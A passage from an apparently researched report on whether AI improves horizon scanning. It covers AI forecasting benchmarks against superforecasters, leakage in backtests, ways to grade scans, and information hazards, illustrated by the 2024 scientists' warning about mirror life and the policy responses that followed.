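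The supplied papers reveal much of the answer, because the real authors had already seen that those six belonged together. Ajith and colleagues also asked systems to predict which earlier papers a given team would build on next. When allowed as many guesses as there were correct answers, the best systems got only 6 or 7 per cent right. Training data from the test year appears to help little with the writing task, since GPT-5.2, which had some, scored slightly lower than GPT-5 when both were given the same information.

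Horizon scanners would probably be most interested in the task of predicting which of 202 research topics would gain or lose ground. The best method explained 17 per cent of the variation between topics, while extending each topic's trend in a straight line explained 15 per cent. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple statistical rules on this task, so their work doesn't show whether a language model would do better.

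They also combined several of the tools to simulate a year of research, adding each day's invented papers to the literature the system could draw on the next day. The invented papers were less varied than the real papers from the same year, and they became more alike over time. The simulated teams and their sources were more varied than the real ones, so the similarity seems to come from the model's writing. A scanning team that repeatedly asks one model for ideas could have the same problem.

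### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

Forecasting is easier to test than finding early signals, because testers can write questions about the near future and wait for the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament on existential risk, does this with ForecastBench, an ongoing test in which AI systems give probabilities for yes-or-no questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that the answers cannot leak from training data, because nobody knows the outcomes when the systems respond.

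Each round has 250 dataset questions and 250 market questions. Software generates the dataset questions from regularly published figures such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting websites. They include questions about one-off events, which the institute regards as a better test of human-like judgement.

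In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and collects forecasts from several models. Another model then reviews the reasoning and gives the final probability. Cassi's system was the first AI system with a named developer to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions.

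Calling the AI systems and the superforecasters "indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than calling them equal. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41 per cent of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems the figure was about 15 per cent, which makes a real difference more plausible. The institute says its results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead.

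Few people had expected this so soon. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey published in February 2026, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. Many respondents doubted that beating it would mean much. One pointed out that if enough systems enter, some system will eventually beat the benchmark by chance.

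### The ageing human baseline

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, is the test's most persistent critic. Its main objection is that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems have answered different questions since, so the institute adjusts statistically for difficulty to compare them with the superforecasters. The institute accepts that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

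Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that those superforecasters worked largely alone and with little chance to update their forecasts, although trials have found that teams do better. An earlier post, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, puts the average at about eight forecasters per question, compared with at least 16 in the company's own work. This is a good reason to think that the best human teams are more accurate than the baseline, but it doesn't cast doubt on how much AI has improved. In April 2026 the company called the superforecasters' lead on market questions "commanding", at 80.3 points to 75.8. By August, Cassi's system was a point ahead of them.

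Good Judgment also complains that some market questions are really dataset questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. It prefers a Financial Times test on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. By the company's account, an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. The sample is small because the test began with the November 2024 decision and the Federal Reserve normally sets rates only eight times a year.

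### Copying the market

The organisers include a recent market price with each market question, and some models repeat it. GPT-4.5 gave the exact price for 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts correlated with the prices at 0.994. Good Judgment asked whether the leading systems were also largely repeating the market prices.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested this on 423,396 forecasts. Of 527 entrants, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market. None was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests, which was large enough that some entrants would appear to beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Judged alone, each beat the market by a margin that luck would rarely produce (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). Dominus considers it fair to judge them alone because other people had singled them out beforehand. That argument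 is weaker for Cassi's system, because the institute had singled it out for its high score on many of the same questions.

Dominus describes the 442 as having lost to the price they saw, but the calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the question and somewhat more accurate. A second calculation in the same analysis uses the price in the question. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale on which always answering 50 per cent scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Someone who copied the price in the question would score about 70.9. In August the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system, the leader, scored 76.6, so it appears to add something to the price. But 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored 70.9 or less and would have done at least as well by copying.

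The human forecasters also saw market prices for all 90 of their market questions, and at least one explicitly used the price as a starting point. Copying prices is therefore not a reason to dismiss only the AI scores. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right standard for systems that can search the internet, and its earlier papers had reported how much the prices help. It has promised new superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, which would update the ageing baseline.

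*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), a preprint by a little-known group, is less favourable to AI. It reports that over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, the leading general-purpose models added almost no information to the market price, while superforecasters added much more. The preprint came out in June, a month before the institute announced its results for Cassi's specialised system.

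### Professional forecasters on the same questions

Metaculus, a forecasting website, avoids relying on an old baseline by paying professional forecasters to answer the same questions as AI systems at the same time. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots answered 297 questions on subjects such as Tesla's deliveries and OpenAI's plans to sell shares. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and the bots could not see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using the other questions, so that luck on the shared questions could not influence the choice. It then combined each group's forecasts into a team forecast.

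The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), published in September, analysed the spring season. Plausible values for the gap between the teams ranged from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been better. The professionals were more accurate on 64 per cent of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

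The newest results, in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), appeared on 1 December. The professionals' lead had shrunk to 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually, compared with nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the bot team lowered its score, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

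Open contests give similar results. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) describes changing his mind about language models. A year earlier, he had written that they could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but by August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. He works with Preseen, a company that makes one of the bots, but the leaderboard is public. Alexander wrote in November that AI now equals or beats top human performance on ordinary forecasting questions. The Metaculus results are better evidence that AI equals top human performance than that it beats it.

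### Short-term questions and new hazards

These results are good evidence that AI can forecast ordinary events a few months ahead. All the questions in the spring tournament had answers by May. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but the ones with known answers are mostly short-term. Many were also nearly settled when the systems answered, since about half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%.

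A new hazard usually has no market price to start from. The institute runs its own simple models, without search tools, with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, the latter barely better than answering 50 per cent every time. Specialised systems that can search for evidence may do much better without a price, but Dominus found no test comparing their performance with and without one. Such a test would be more useful than another leaderboard of market questions to anyone thinking of using AI to assess unfamiliar risks.

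AI systems readily answer questions about the distant future, but their answers are hard to check. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July essay on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes asking two systems for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. One gave 7 per cent and the other 8.8, while a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. All three may have relied on the same published evidence, and nobody will know the outcome until 2040. The same systems put the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI at 1 and 2.2 per cent, but the essay does not accept these numbers because such an unusual event was probably outside what the systems do well.

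Questions about hazards are also often conditional, such as how likely an accident is if a technology becomes cheap. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to thought AI had probably improved but was still behind the top superforecasters. The institute is now testing whether AI can predict the effects of a decision in *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes, which they can't do with a real hazard.

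There may also be a limit to how accurate anyone's forecasts can become. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because chance affects those events too much. Results so far are consistent with their prediction, but AI has only just caught up, and tournaments over the next year or two should test the prediction much better.

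If they are right, AI's main contribution will be cheaper forecasts. The forecast about colds took five minutes and cost $8. At that price, the organisers of the 2020 bioengineering scan could have obtained a probability for each of their 83 proposed issues for $664, if someone had first turned each issue into a precise question. In Good Judgment's trials, AI was poor at this step. Its questions relied on data that did not exist, left unclear what would count as a yes or no, and missed the political context that would have made the answers useful.

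## How an improvement from AI could be measured

No published study appears to show that a scan done with AI anticipates events better than one done without it. Researchers could look for such evidence by grading old lists, running backtests, registering AI and human lists now for later grading, or running the same scan with and without AI. They first have to decide what counts as better, because AI may improve a scan by one measure and worsen it by another.

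### A longer list with one more success

In a hypothetical example, a panel working without AI lists 15 issues, and a similar panel with AI lists 25. Ten developments in their field become important over the following decade. The panel without AI had named six of them, and the panel with AI had named seven.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Issues named | 15 | 25 |
| Successes | 6 | 7 |
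| False alarms | 9 | 18 |
| Missed developments | 4 | 3 |
| Recall | 60% | 70% |
| Precision | 40% | 28% |
| F1 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

F1 is lower with AI, but it doesn't account for the loss from each kind of mistake. If M is the loss from missing an important development and R is the loss from reviewing a false alarm, the total loss is 4M + 9R without AI and 3M + 18R with it. The list made with AI is therefore better if M is more than nine times R.

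If each review takes £2,000 of staff time, the longer list pays for itself when a miss costs more than £18,000. A small charity that would lose £10,000 by hearing late about a new pesticide should prefer the shorter list, and a health ministry worried about epidemics should prefer the longer one. But M includes only the loss that a warning would have prevented. If officials act on one warning in five, a miss has to cost more than £90,000 for the longer list to be worthwhile. R also rises steeply if officials respond to false alarms with expensive precautions.

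Even when the longer list is better, AI may not be the reason. A panel that names more issues will usually catch more of the important ones, with or without AI. If one of the next ten issues in the first panel's ranking also became important, that panel could have matched the result by publishing 25 issues.

A difference of one success could also easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise in recall from 60 to 70 per cent, researchers would need about 350 important developments for each method. Grading both methods on the same developments would reduce that number to about 80 at best, and few fields produce that many serious hazards in a decade.

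### Four ways to test a scan

The table gives rough costs and waiting times for the four designs.

| Design | Cost | Wait for a result | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade old lists | Weeks of expert time | None, if the lists are old enough | Graders' views of what became important |
| Backtest | Mostly the work of building an answer key | Days or weeks | Leakage |
| Register lists now | Low at first, with grading to pay for later | Often ten years or more | Issues too vague to grade |
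| Scan with and without AI | At least two full panels | Weeks for ratings, years for outcomes | Differences between the panels |

### Grading old lists

The conservation scientists who revisited their 2009 list used this design. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues had earlier used it in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004) to evaluate Britain's main early-warning system for health technology as if it were a diagnostic test. Scanners had predicted which new technologies would have an impact, and experts judged the impact three to five years later. The scanners had picked out 71 per cent of the technologies that proved important, but only 14 per cent of their picks proved important.

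Simpson and colleagues considered this accuracy acceptable. It amounts to about six false alarms for every success, which is tolerable if each one requires only a short review. The recall figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 36 to 92 per cent, as one would expect if only about seven technologies had proved important and the scanners had picked five of them.

The study also reports that the scanners correctly dismissed 73 per cent of the unimportant technologies. Researchers can calculate such a figure only for a fixed list, so the study measured how well the scanners sorted technologies they already knew about. A technology they had never come across would not have counted as a miss.

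Grading takes a lot of work. Muehlhauser considered grading some old long-range forecasts and decided that the results would probably not justify the effort. The larger problem is that lists old enough to grade predate current AI. Even when the World Economic Forum's 2026 list is old enough, comparing it with the Forum's earlier lists will give only weak evidence about AI's effect, because different technologies were emerging each year.

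### Backtests

A backtest uses past cases, so researchers don't have to wait for outcomes and can repeat it for every new model. A human panel can't take the same test because its members already know what happened, so the only fair human comparison is with lists that people made at the time.

Leakage is the main source of error, and it can enter through the choice of questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026. A system that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because nobody could yet have confirmed a yes. The answers to at least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 per cent in another, could be inferred this way. The paper recommends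 keeping only questions for which every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test.

Researchers create a similar problem when they write questions from later news reports, because journalists mostly report things that happened. One dataset asked whether a body would turn up in a bin on a particular block in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A backtest of hazard scanning can easily have the same fault, since the hazards that come to mind are the ones that materialised. If the test includes few scares that came to nothing, a system that treats everything as dangerous will score well.

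Search engines can also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and asked for pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only during the pandemic. The pages may well have been old, but the search engine probably ranked them using what people later found interesting. Telling a model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem either. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge date from before a cut-off. The paper proposes software that checks the date of each claim in a model's reasoning and allows only verified claims into the forecast.

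The usual check for leakage is to compare a model's scores on events from before and after the end of its training. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on ForecastBench questions that were settled after each model's training had ended, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions, which an auditor would normally take as a sign of leakage. The likely reason is that a model's knowledge is greatest for the period just before its training ended, and this knowledge goes out of date. Equal scores before and after the cut-off don't prove that a test is free of leakage either, because other influences can cancel out its effect.

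Zhang and Stadie propose two better checks. The first looks for a sudden jump in errors at the model's training cutoff, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually while memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The second compares the model with one whose training ended before the events in the test. Both checks worked on models in which Zhang and Stadie had planted leaks. When they applied the checks to leading models, they found one clear sign of leakage, and no significant leakage in five models that the usual check would have flagged as suspicious. The checks could have missed small leaks, but the result is a good reason to keep using backtests.

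Hazards are especially difficult to backtest because leakage inflates scores most for events that surprised people and then received heavy coverage, as major disasters usually do. In Zhang and Stadie's model of leakage, a memory of the outcome pulls the forecast part of the way towards the truth. Suppose a forecaster with no such memory would have given an epidemic a 10 per cent chance, and it happened. The squared error is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81. A system with a vague memory of the epidemic might move halfway to the truth and forecast 55 per cent, which cuts the error by three-quarters, to (0.55 − 1)² = 0.20. If the forecast without leakage had been 90 per cent, the error would have been only 0.01, and even a perfect memory could have removed no more than that.

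Researchers could avoid leakage by using only models whose training ended before the test period. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a strict version of BackTrend would require this. Those models would be older and weaker than the ones scanners use. A test of ten-year foresight would need a model whose training ended in 2016, before anyone had built a language model capable of the task.

### Registering lists now

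If people and AI systems submit their lists before anyone knows the outcome, none of these leaks can occur. Paleka and colleagues call live testing the gold standard for forecasters, and Muehlhauser wrote in 2019 that the ideal study of long-range forecasting would compare different methods in a series of such experiments.

The drawback is having to wait for forecasts to come due. Doos (2017), in *Past speculations of future*, found that forecasts of health technology reached 11.6 years ahead on average, and some reached 33. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied expert judgement using questions about politics and economics that reached up to 25 years ahead. Muehlhauser notes that when Tetlock published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year questions had come due, and the last were expected to come due by 2026.

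By the time a ten-year trial of today's AI ended, people would have long since stopped using the systems it tested. The trial could still show which kinds of hazard AI tends to overlook, if later models have the same weaknesses. But an agency deciding next year whether to buy an AI scanning tool can't wait ten years for the results. Shorter trials are possible, although they favour developments that were already close to happening when the scan took place.

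A registered list is also useless if nobody can tell what would count as a success. *Trouble on the horizon* recommends that scanners estimate when each issue will emerge, for example when the mainstream media will first report it, so that someone can later review the outcome. These estimates are easy to add and would help show whether AI gives more lead time or only more issues.

Some pairs of human and AI lists already exist. *Setting research priorities for global pandemic preparedness*, by Song, Adeloye and colleagues, compared the priorities of an international group of experts with ChatGPT's. Reviewers could revisit both lists in ten years, but they would have to decide what counts as success, because a research priority is a judgement about what scientists should study rather than a prediction.

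### Running the scan with and without AI

The most direct design is to give similar panels the same task and let only some of them use AI. It also takes the most resources. The 2020 bioengineering scan needed 38 participants and a workshop to produce one list, and researchers would need several panels with AI and several without, because a difference between just two panels could come from their members rather than from AI.

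Medical researchers have made simpler comparisons for literature screening, in which people or software read thousands of abstracts to find the relevant studies. Their results differ widely. In *Performance of Two AI Approaches in ASReview Compared With Manual Screening*, people took 19 hours to screen 4,690 abstracts on dementia care and ended up with 30 studies. Two AI methods took 4.3 and 5.5 hours but found only 16 and 21 of the 30. Both stopped after 50 irrelevant abstracts in a row, so they might have found more if they had continued longer.

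*Leveraging AI to Optimize Maintenance of Health Evidence* reports a much better result at a public health service. AI removed 70 per cent of 9,759 references without wrongly excluding any, and checks on about 13,800 more found one mistake. If AI's performance can vary this much between literature searches, one successful trial in horizon scanning would be weak evidence of how well AI would do in other scans.

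Both studies used people's selections as the answer key, so AI could lose marks for missing something people had found but could not gain any for finding something they had missed. That is acceptable for a tool meant to save time, but in a test of horizon scanning it would hide the most important benefit, which is finding what people miss.

In a trial with panels, researchers can't at first check the lists against what happened, so for quick results they have to ask people to rate them. Fröhling and colleagues had 170 experts rate the automated lists and a separate group of 120 rate the human lists, and one group may have been stricter than the other. Seven senior specialists rated risks from both kinds of list, which is a more direct comparison but a very small sample.

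Raters may also recognize unlabeled AI entries, because a model tends to write in a uniform style. They might score those entries lower because they distrust AI, or higher because the entries are well written. An editor could rewrite every entry in the same style to hide the difference, but might also improve some of the ideas.

Researchers also have to decide how many times to run the AI. Fröhling and colleagues ran their system 30 times for each product, and it kept adding new risks until about the twentieth run. Running it only once would underestimate how many risks it could find, but running it 20 times would give people a much longer list to check. The comparison should include the work of checking it.

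### Warnings that succeed

In all of these designs except the backtest, a good warning can also look wrong because it prevented the event it predicted. Simpson and colleagues point out that the main purpose of an early-warning system in health care is to help control the spread of new technologies. If the system works, those technologies will have less impact than predicted, and the predictions will look less accurate.

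In the invented example, suppose officials act on two of the seven correct warnings from the panel with AI and prevent the harm. A reviewer would then find five successes among the 25 issues, and eight important developments in all. Precision would drop from 28 to 20 per cent and recall from 70 to 62.5 per cent, although the scan did what its organisers wanted.

This can also bias a comparison between two lists. If officials see only the list made with AI, they can act on hazards that appear on that list alone, and its score won't include those successes. They can't act on hazards that appear only on the other list, so that list's score will still include its successes.

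A reviewer can partly correct for this by looking for evidence that somebody acted, such as the agreement on fishing in the central Arctic Ocean. Reviewers still have to guess what would have happened without the action, but they should require the evidence, because otherwise the organisers of any scan could claim that its false alarms were disasters they had prevented.

Keeping both lists secret until the grading would remove the problem, but the organisers would be withholding warnings that might prevent harm. Some hazard lists have to stay secret anyway because publishing them could help someone cause the harm. Only people with permission to read such a list can grade it. There may be few of them, and some may have helped write it. Outsiders would find the result hard to trust, even if the graders were scrupulous.

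### What scanners need to write down

Puñal-Riobóo and colleagues recommend regular checks on Spain's scanning programme, and *Ready for the future?*, a study of how European countries scan for new medicines, advises countries to monitor how well their systems perform. Reviewers can assess performance only if the original scanners kept adequate records.

In April 2026 Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues published what they believe is the first reporting checklist for horizon scans of health technology. It has 35 items, 28 of them mandatory. When they applied it to 17 reports from their own centre, 20 items scored below 50 per cent. Fewer than half the reports explained how the scanners decided which signals to include, and about a third stated what data and other materials were available to readers.

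Under the checklist, scanners should name any AI tool they used for searching, give its version number, and describe any automation they used to select signals or extract data. A reviewer in 2032 will need these details because otherwise a scan that used a small model to summarise news and one that used a leading model to propose issues would both count as "with AI".

The checklist also has an optional item for listing technologies that nearly qualified, with the reasons for leaving them out. Such a list would help a reviewer check whether a longer list made without AI would have done as well as one made with it. Only 9 per cent of the reports to which the item applied included one.

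Registering a protocol in advance would make it harder for scanners to change their rules after seeing the results. The checklist requires scanners to say whether they registered a protocol, but it does not require them to register one. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues explain that confidentiality agreements with the organisations that commission scans sometimes rule out a public protocol.

Inconsistent vocabulary also makes scans hard to compare. In health scanning, "subgroup" can mean a set of patients or a set of devices. *IOATLAS* (O'Keefe, Green and colleagues, 2025) presents a free online glossary that defines 148 kinds of information that scanners collect, drawn from 24 earlier projects at the same centre. Shared definitions should make it easier to pool results from many small scans, which a reviewer will need to do if each scan contains only a handful of successes.

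Eight specialists from the centre wrote the checklist and tested it on their colleagues' reports, and plan to consult outside experts through a Delphi exercise. The checklist may need larger changes before it suits scans for hazards. None of the 17 reports covered "wild cards", meaning unlikely events with very large effects, because the centre mostly looks for technologies that health services may soon want to buy. The checklist asks scanners to define how far ahead they are looking, but not to give probabilities or a rule for what would count as a success, so they could complete all 35 items and still publish a list that nobody could grade.

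## The risk of producing or spreading dangerous ideas

Reviewers want scanners to publish as much as possible, including the issues that nearly made the list. For some hazards, that record could help someone cause the harm. Nick Bostrom (2011) named this problem in *Information Hazards*, which defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A danger made up by a chatbot is therefore not an information hazard, although someone still has to spend time finding out that it is false.

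### Methods, ideas and attention

The most obvious danger is spreading specific details, such as the blueprint for a nuclear weapon, which Bostrom calls a data hazard. A general idea can also be dangerous, because a capable reader can work out the details, and sometimes just learning that something is possible makes people more likely to attempt it. Bostrom calls this an idea hazard. An attention hazard arises when someone makes an already public idea more prominent.

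Horizon scans rarely contain detailed methods, so their main risks are giving attackers ideas and drawing attention to particular ones. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, and an attacker has to search for one that works. Suppose an attacker could investigate any of 1,000 ideas, five of which would work. Choosing at random, the attacker would need 167 tries on average to find one. If a panel publishes a list of 20 ideas, two of which would work, an attacker choosing at random from the list would need seven tries on average.

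Ranking the list or improving its precision would shorten the search further, so the better a list of hazards is, the more sensitive it is. If the panel describes the hazards as neglected, readers can also infer that few people are working on defences. Defenders save the same search time, but an attacker needs only one hazard from the list, while defenders have to deal with every serious one.

Bostrom's paper catalogues these harms without estimating how common or serious they are. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" memoir that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

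### Who would use the information

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) applies Bostrom's idea to biology and argues that the right amount of openness depends on who might use the information. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, they will probably think of an easy idea themselves, so publishing it does little harm and helps defenders. If they are numerous and unskilled, many of them may be unable to come up with even an easy idea on their own. The danger also depends on what else an attacker lacks, and it is greatest when the information supplies the missing piece that is hardest to obtain.

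Lewis and colleagues give two examples of attention causing harm. When countries agreed in the 1920s to ban the use of biological weapons, Japan took this as a sign that Western powers thought the weapons useful, and developed its own. Decades later, American worries about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin a biological weapons programme. These examples are good evidence that attackers notice what defenders fear. They don't show that silence would have been better, because a treaty can't restrain anyone unless people can discuss it.

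Secrecy can also do damage. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not seem to neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment was available, but this also limited how many laboratories could work on one. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings, including the claim about antitoxins. More openness would probably have exposed the mistake sooner.

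Trying to restrict information late may be the worst choice. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made a bird flu virus contagious between mammals. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which the US government had set up after the Fink report, recommended against publishing this work and a similar study. Both papers came out in 2012, after months of publicity. Lewis and colleagues point out that such disputes draw attention to the information and show attackers which approaches experts fear most.

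They recommend deciding how to handle the results before the work begins. The biologist Kevin Esvelt similarly told MIT News that scientists in fields with clear hazards should send their research plans to a few reviewers before doing any experiments. The equivalent for a scan is to decide who may see the long list before anyone proposes an issue for it.

### How scientists came to warn about mirror life

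The best-documented recent decision of this kind concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Some scientists fear that immune systems and natural predators would fail to recognise them, and that they could then spread out of control. Nobody has made a mirror organism, and most estimates put that ability 10 to 30 years away.

The first warning about mirror life came in 1992, when chemists at Purdue University briefly pointed out the danger in the journal *Science*. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists discussed the danger informally for decades, but nobody assessed the risk thoroughly until 2024.

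*No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) describes how specialists overlooked the danger of mirror bacteria. In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest exciting projects for the US National Science Foundation, and mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, a synthetic biologist who was there, recalls that no immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended. The foundation then awarded about $4 million for early work. A broader panel might have raised the danger that day.

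The concern came instead from something like a horizon scan. In about 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that had commissioned the study of old forecasts, began compiling files on catastrophic biological risks, and one of its staff suggested looking at mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Esvelt's biosecurity research, including his work on mirror life. In February 2022 Esvelt took his worries to David Relman, the Stanford microbiologist who had co-chaired the National Academies' 2006 review, hoping Relman would find a mistake.

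Relman could not find one, and neither could the ecologists and immunologists he consulted. A growing group spent late 2023 and early 2024 trying to disprove the claim that mirror organisms would threaten life on Earth. Some members had worked towards making such organisms, including Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues write in *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* that most of them were sceptical at first.

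The group told governments before it told the public. In the second half of 2024, its members briefed the White House, American defence and intelligence officials, the United Nations, and the governments of Britain and Singapore, and reached the Chinese government indirectly. In *The Doomsday Organism*, Zadeh describes Glass briefing a security committee of synthetic biologists under embargo a few weeks before publication. The accepted manuscript, now in a public archive, is still marked "Confidential: Not for Further Circulation" at the top of each page.

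On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists, two of them Nobel laureates, published the warning in *Science* alongside a 299-page technical report. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They also asked other scientists to look for errors in their analysis.

### Why they published

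The technical report acknowledges that publication draws attention to a potentially destructive development, which is not always the best way to reduce a threat. It gives two reasons for publishing anyway. The first is that well-meaning scientists would probably have created mirror bacteria eventually if nobody had raised serious concerns. Australia's government reasoned similarly in 2001. It allowed researchers to publish a study in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, because other scientists might otherwise have made a dangerous virus by accident.

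The second reason is that making a mirror bacterium within a decade would take a large team, a big budget and years of work. The warning therefore gives a would-be attacker little to act on soon, and governments have time to build safeguards. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, call this a "rare and promising policy opportunity".

The first reason is stronger because the people most likely to create the hazard were scientists who would stop once they understood it. It would not apply to a hazard that only a malicious person would pursue. The second reason holds only if governments build the safeguards in time, because nobody can withdraw the warning when the work becomes easier. George Church, who signed the warning, has also been less reassuring about present obstacles. Zadeh quotes him as saying that a "sufficiently mischievous" person could already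 start from the published literature.

The group could have published the short article and shown the technical report only to verified readers, as Lewis and colleagues suggest for some information. Less detail would have circulated, but other readers would have had to accept an extraordinary claim on the authority of its signatories, and critics would have had little to examine.

### The objections

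Most published criticism is about the science or the proposed limits on research. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas, told Ornes that mirror life is "about position 382" on his list of things that could harm humanity. He told Zadeh that mirror organisms would struggle to find food and face fierce competition from natural ones. He fears that restrictions on something 25 years away could prevent useful discoveries.

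Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. His laboratory is trying to build a piece of mirror-image cell machinery that might help to make drugs, and some of the scientists behind the warning want research to stop before anyone builds it. Alexander Titus, a member of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, says the subject distracts from measurable biological threats. He worries that biosecurity specialists are starting to raise false alarms.

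None of the critics Ornes and Zadeh quote argues that the group should have kept the risk secret. This may be because they doubt that the danger is serious or close, in which case publishing it reveals nothing dangerous. People who think the idea is dangerous to publicise also have a reason not to say so in a magazine.

Publication has at least allowed others to test the claims. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has run computer simulations to test one claim and listed low-risk experiments to test others, with grants to support the work. The evidence that immune systems would fail is still uncertain, but experiments can reduce that uncertainty without creating a mirror organism.

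### What governments and funders did

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February to April 2025 | 96 researchers, funders and policymakers | Signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks |
| October 2025 | UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder | Added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse |
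| November 2025 | Renaissance Philanthropy, an American non-profit | Explained why it would not fund work towards mirror organisms |
| By February 2026 | UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee | Recommended a precautionary global moratorium |
| March 2026 | The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board | Called on scientists to define clear red lines |
| July 2026 | US government | Prohibited federal funding for creating mirror organisms |

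The American rule is the firmest of these. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote includes creating mirror organisms among the barred experiments. According to ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, this policy replaces the 2024 one that President Trump had ordered officials to revise.

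The policy does not ban privately funded work; a ban would need new legislation. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) gives mid-November 2026 as the policy's starting date, and federal agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance. Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues (2026) were still explaining the basic facts to officials in November, in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, to give policy discussions a shared starting point. Two years after the warning, the safeguards its signatories wanted were far from complete.

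It is still a quick response to a hazard that does not yet exist. Two of the signatories wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Private conversations might have been enough to stop it, since only a few laboratories were involved and Adamala had changed her mind before publication. But keeping the danger secret would have prevented funders from publicly refusing to support the research and left future scientists unaware of the risk.

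The public hardly noticed the warning. The bioethicist Laurie Zoloth told Zadeh that she had expected an outcry and was shocked when none came. That may have been fortunate, because the warning reached specialists and funders without making the idea famous.

### Openness or restraint

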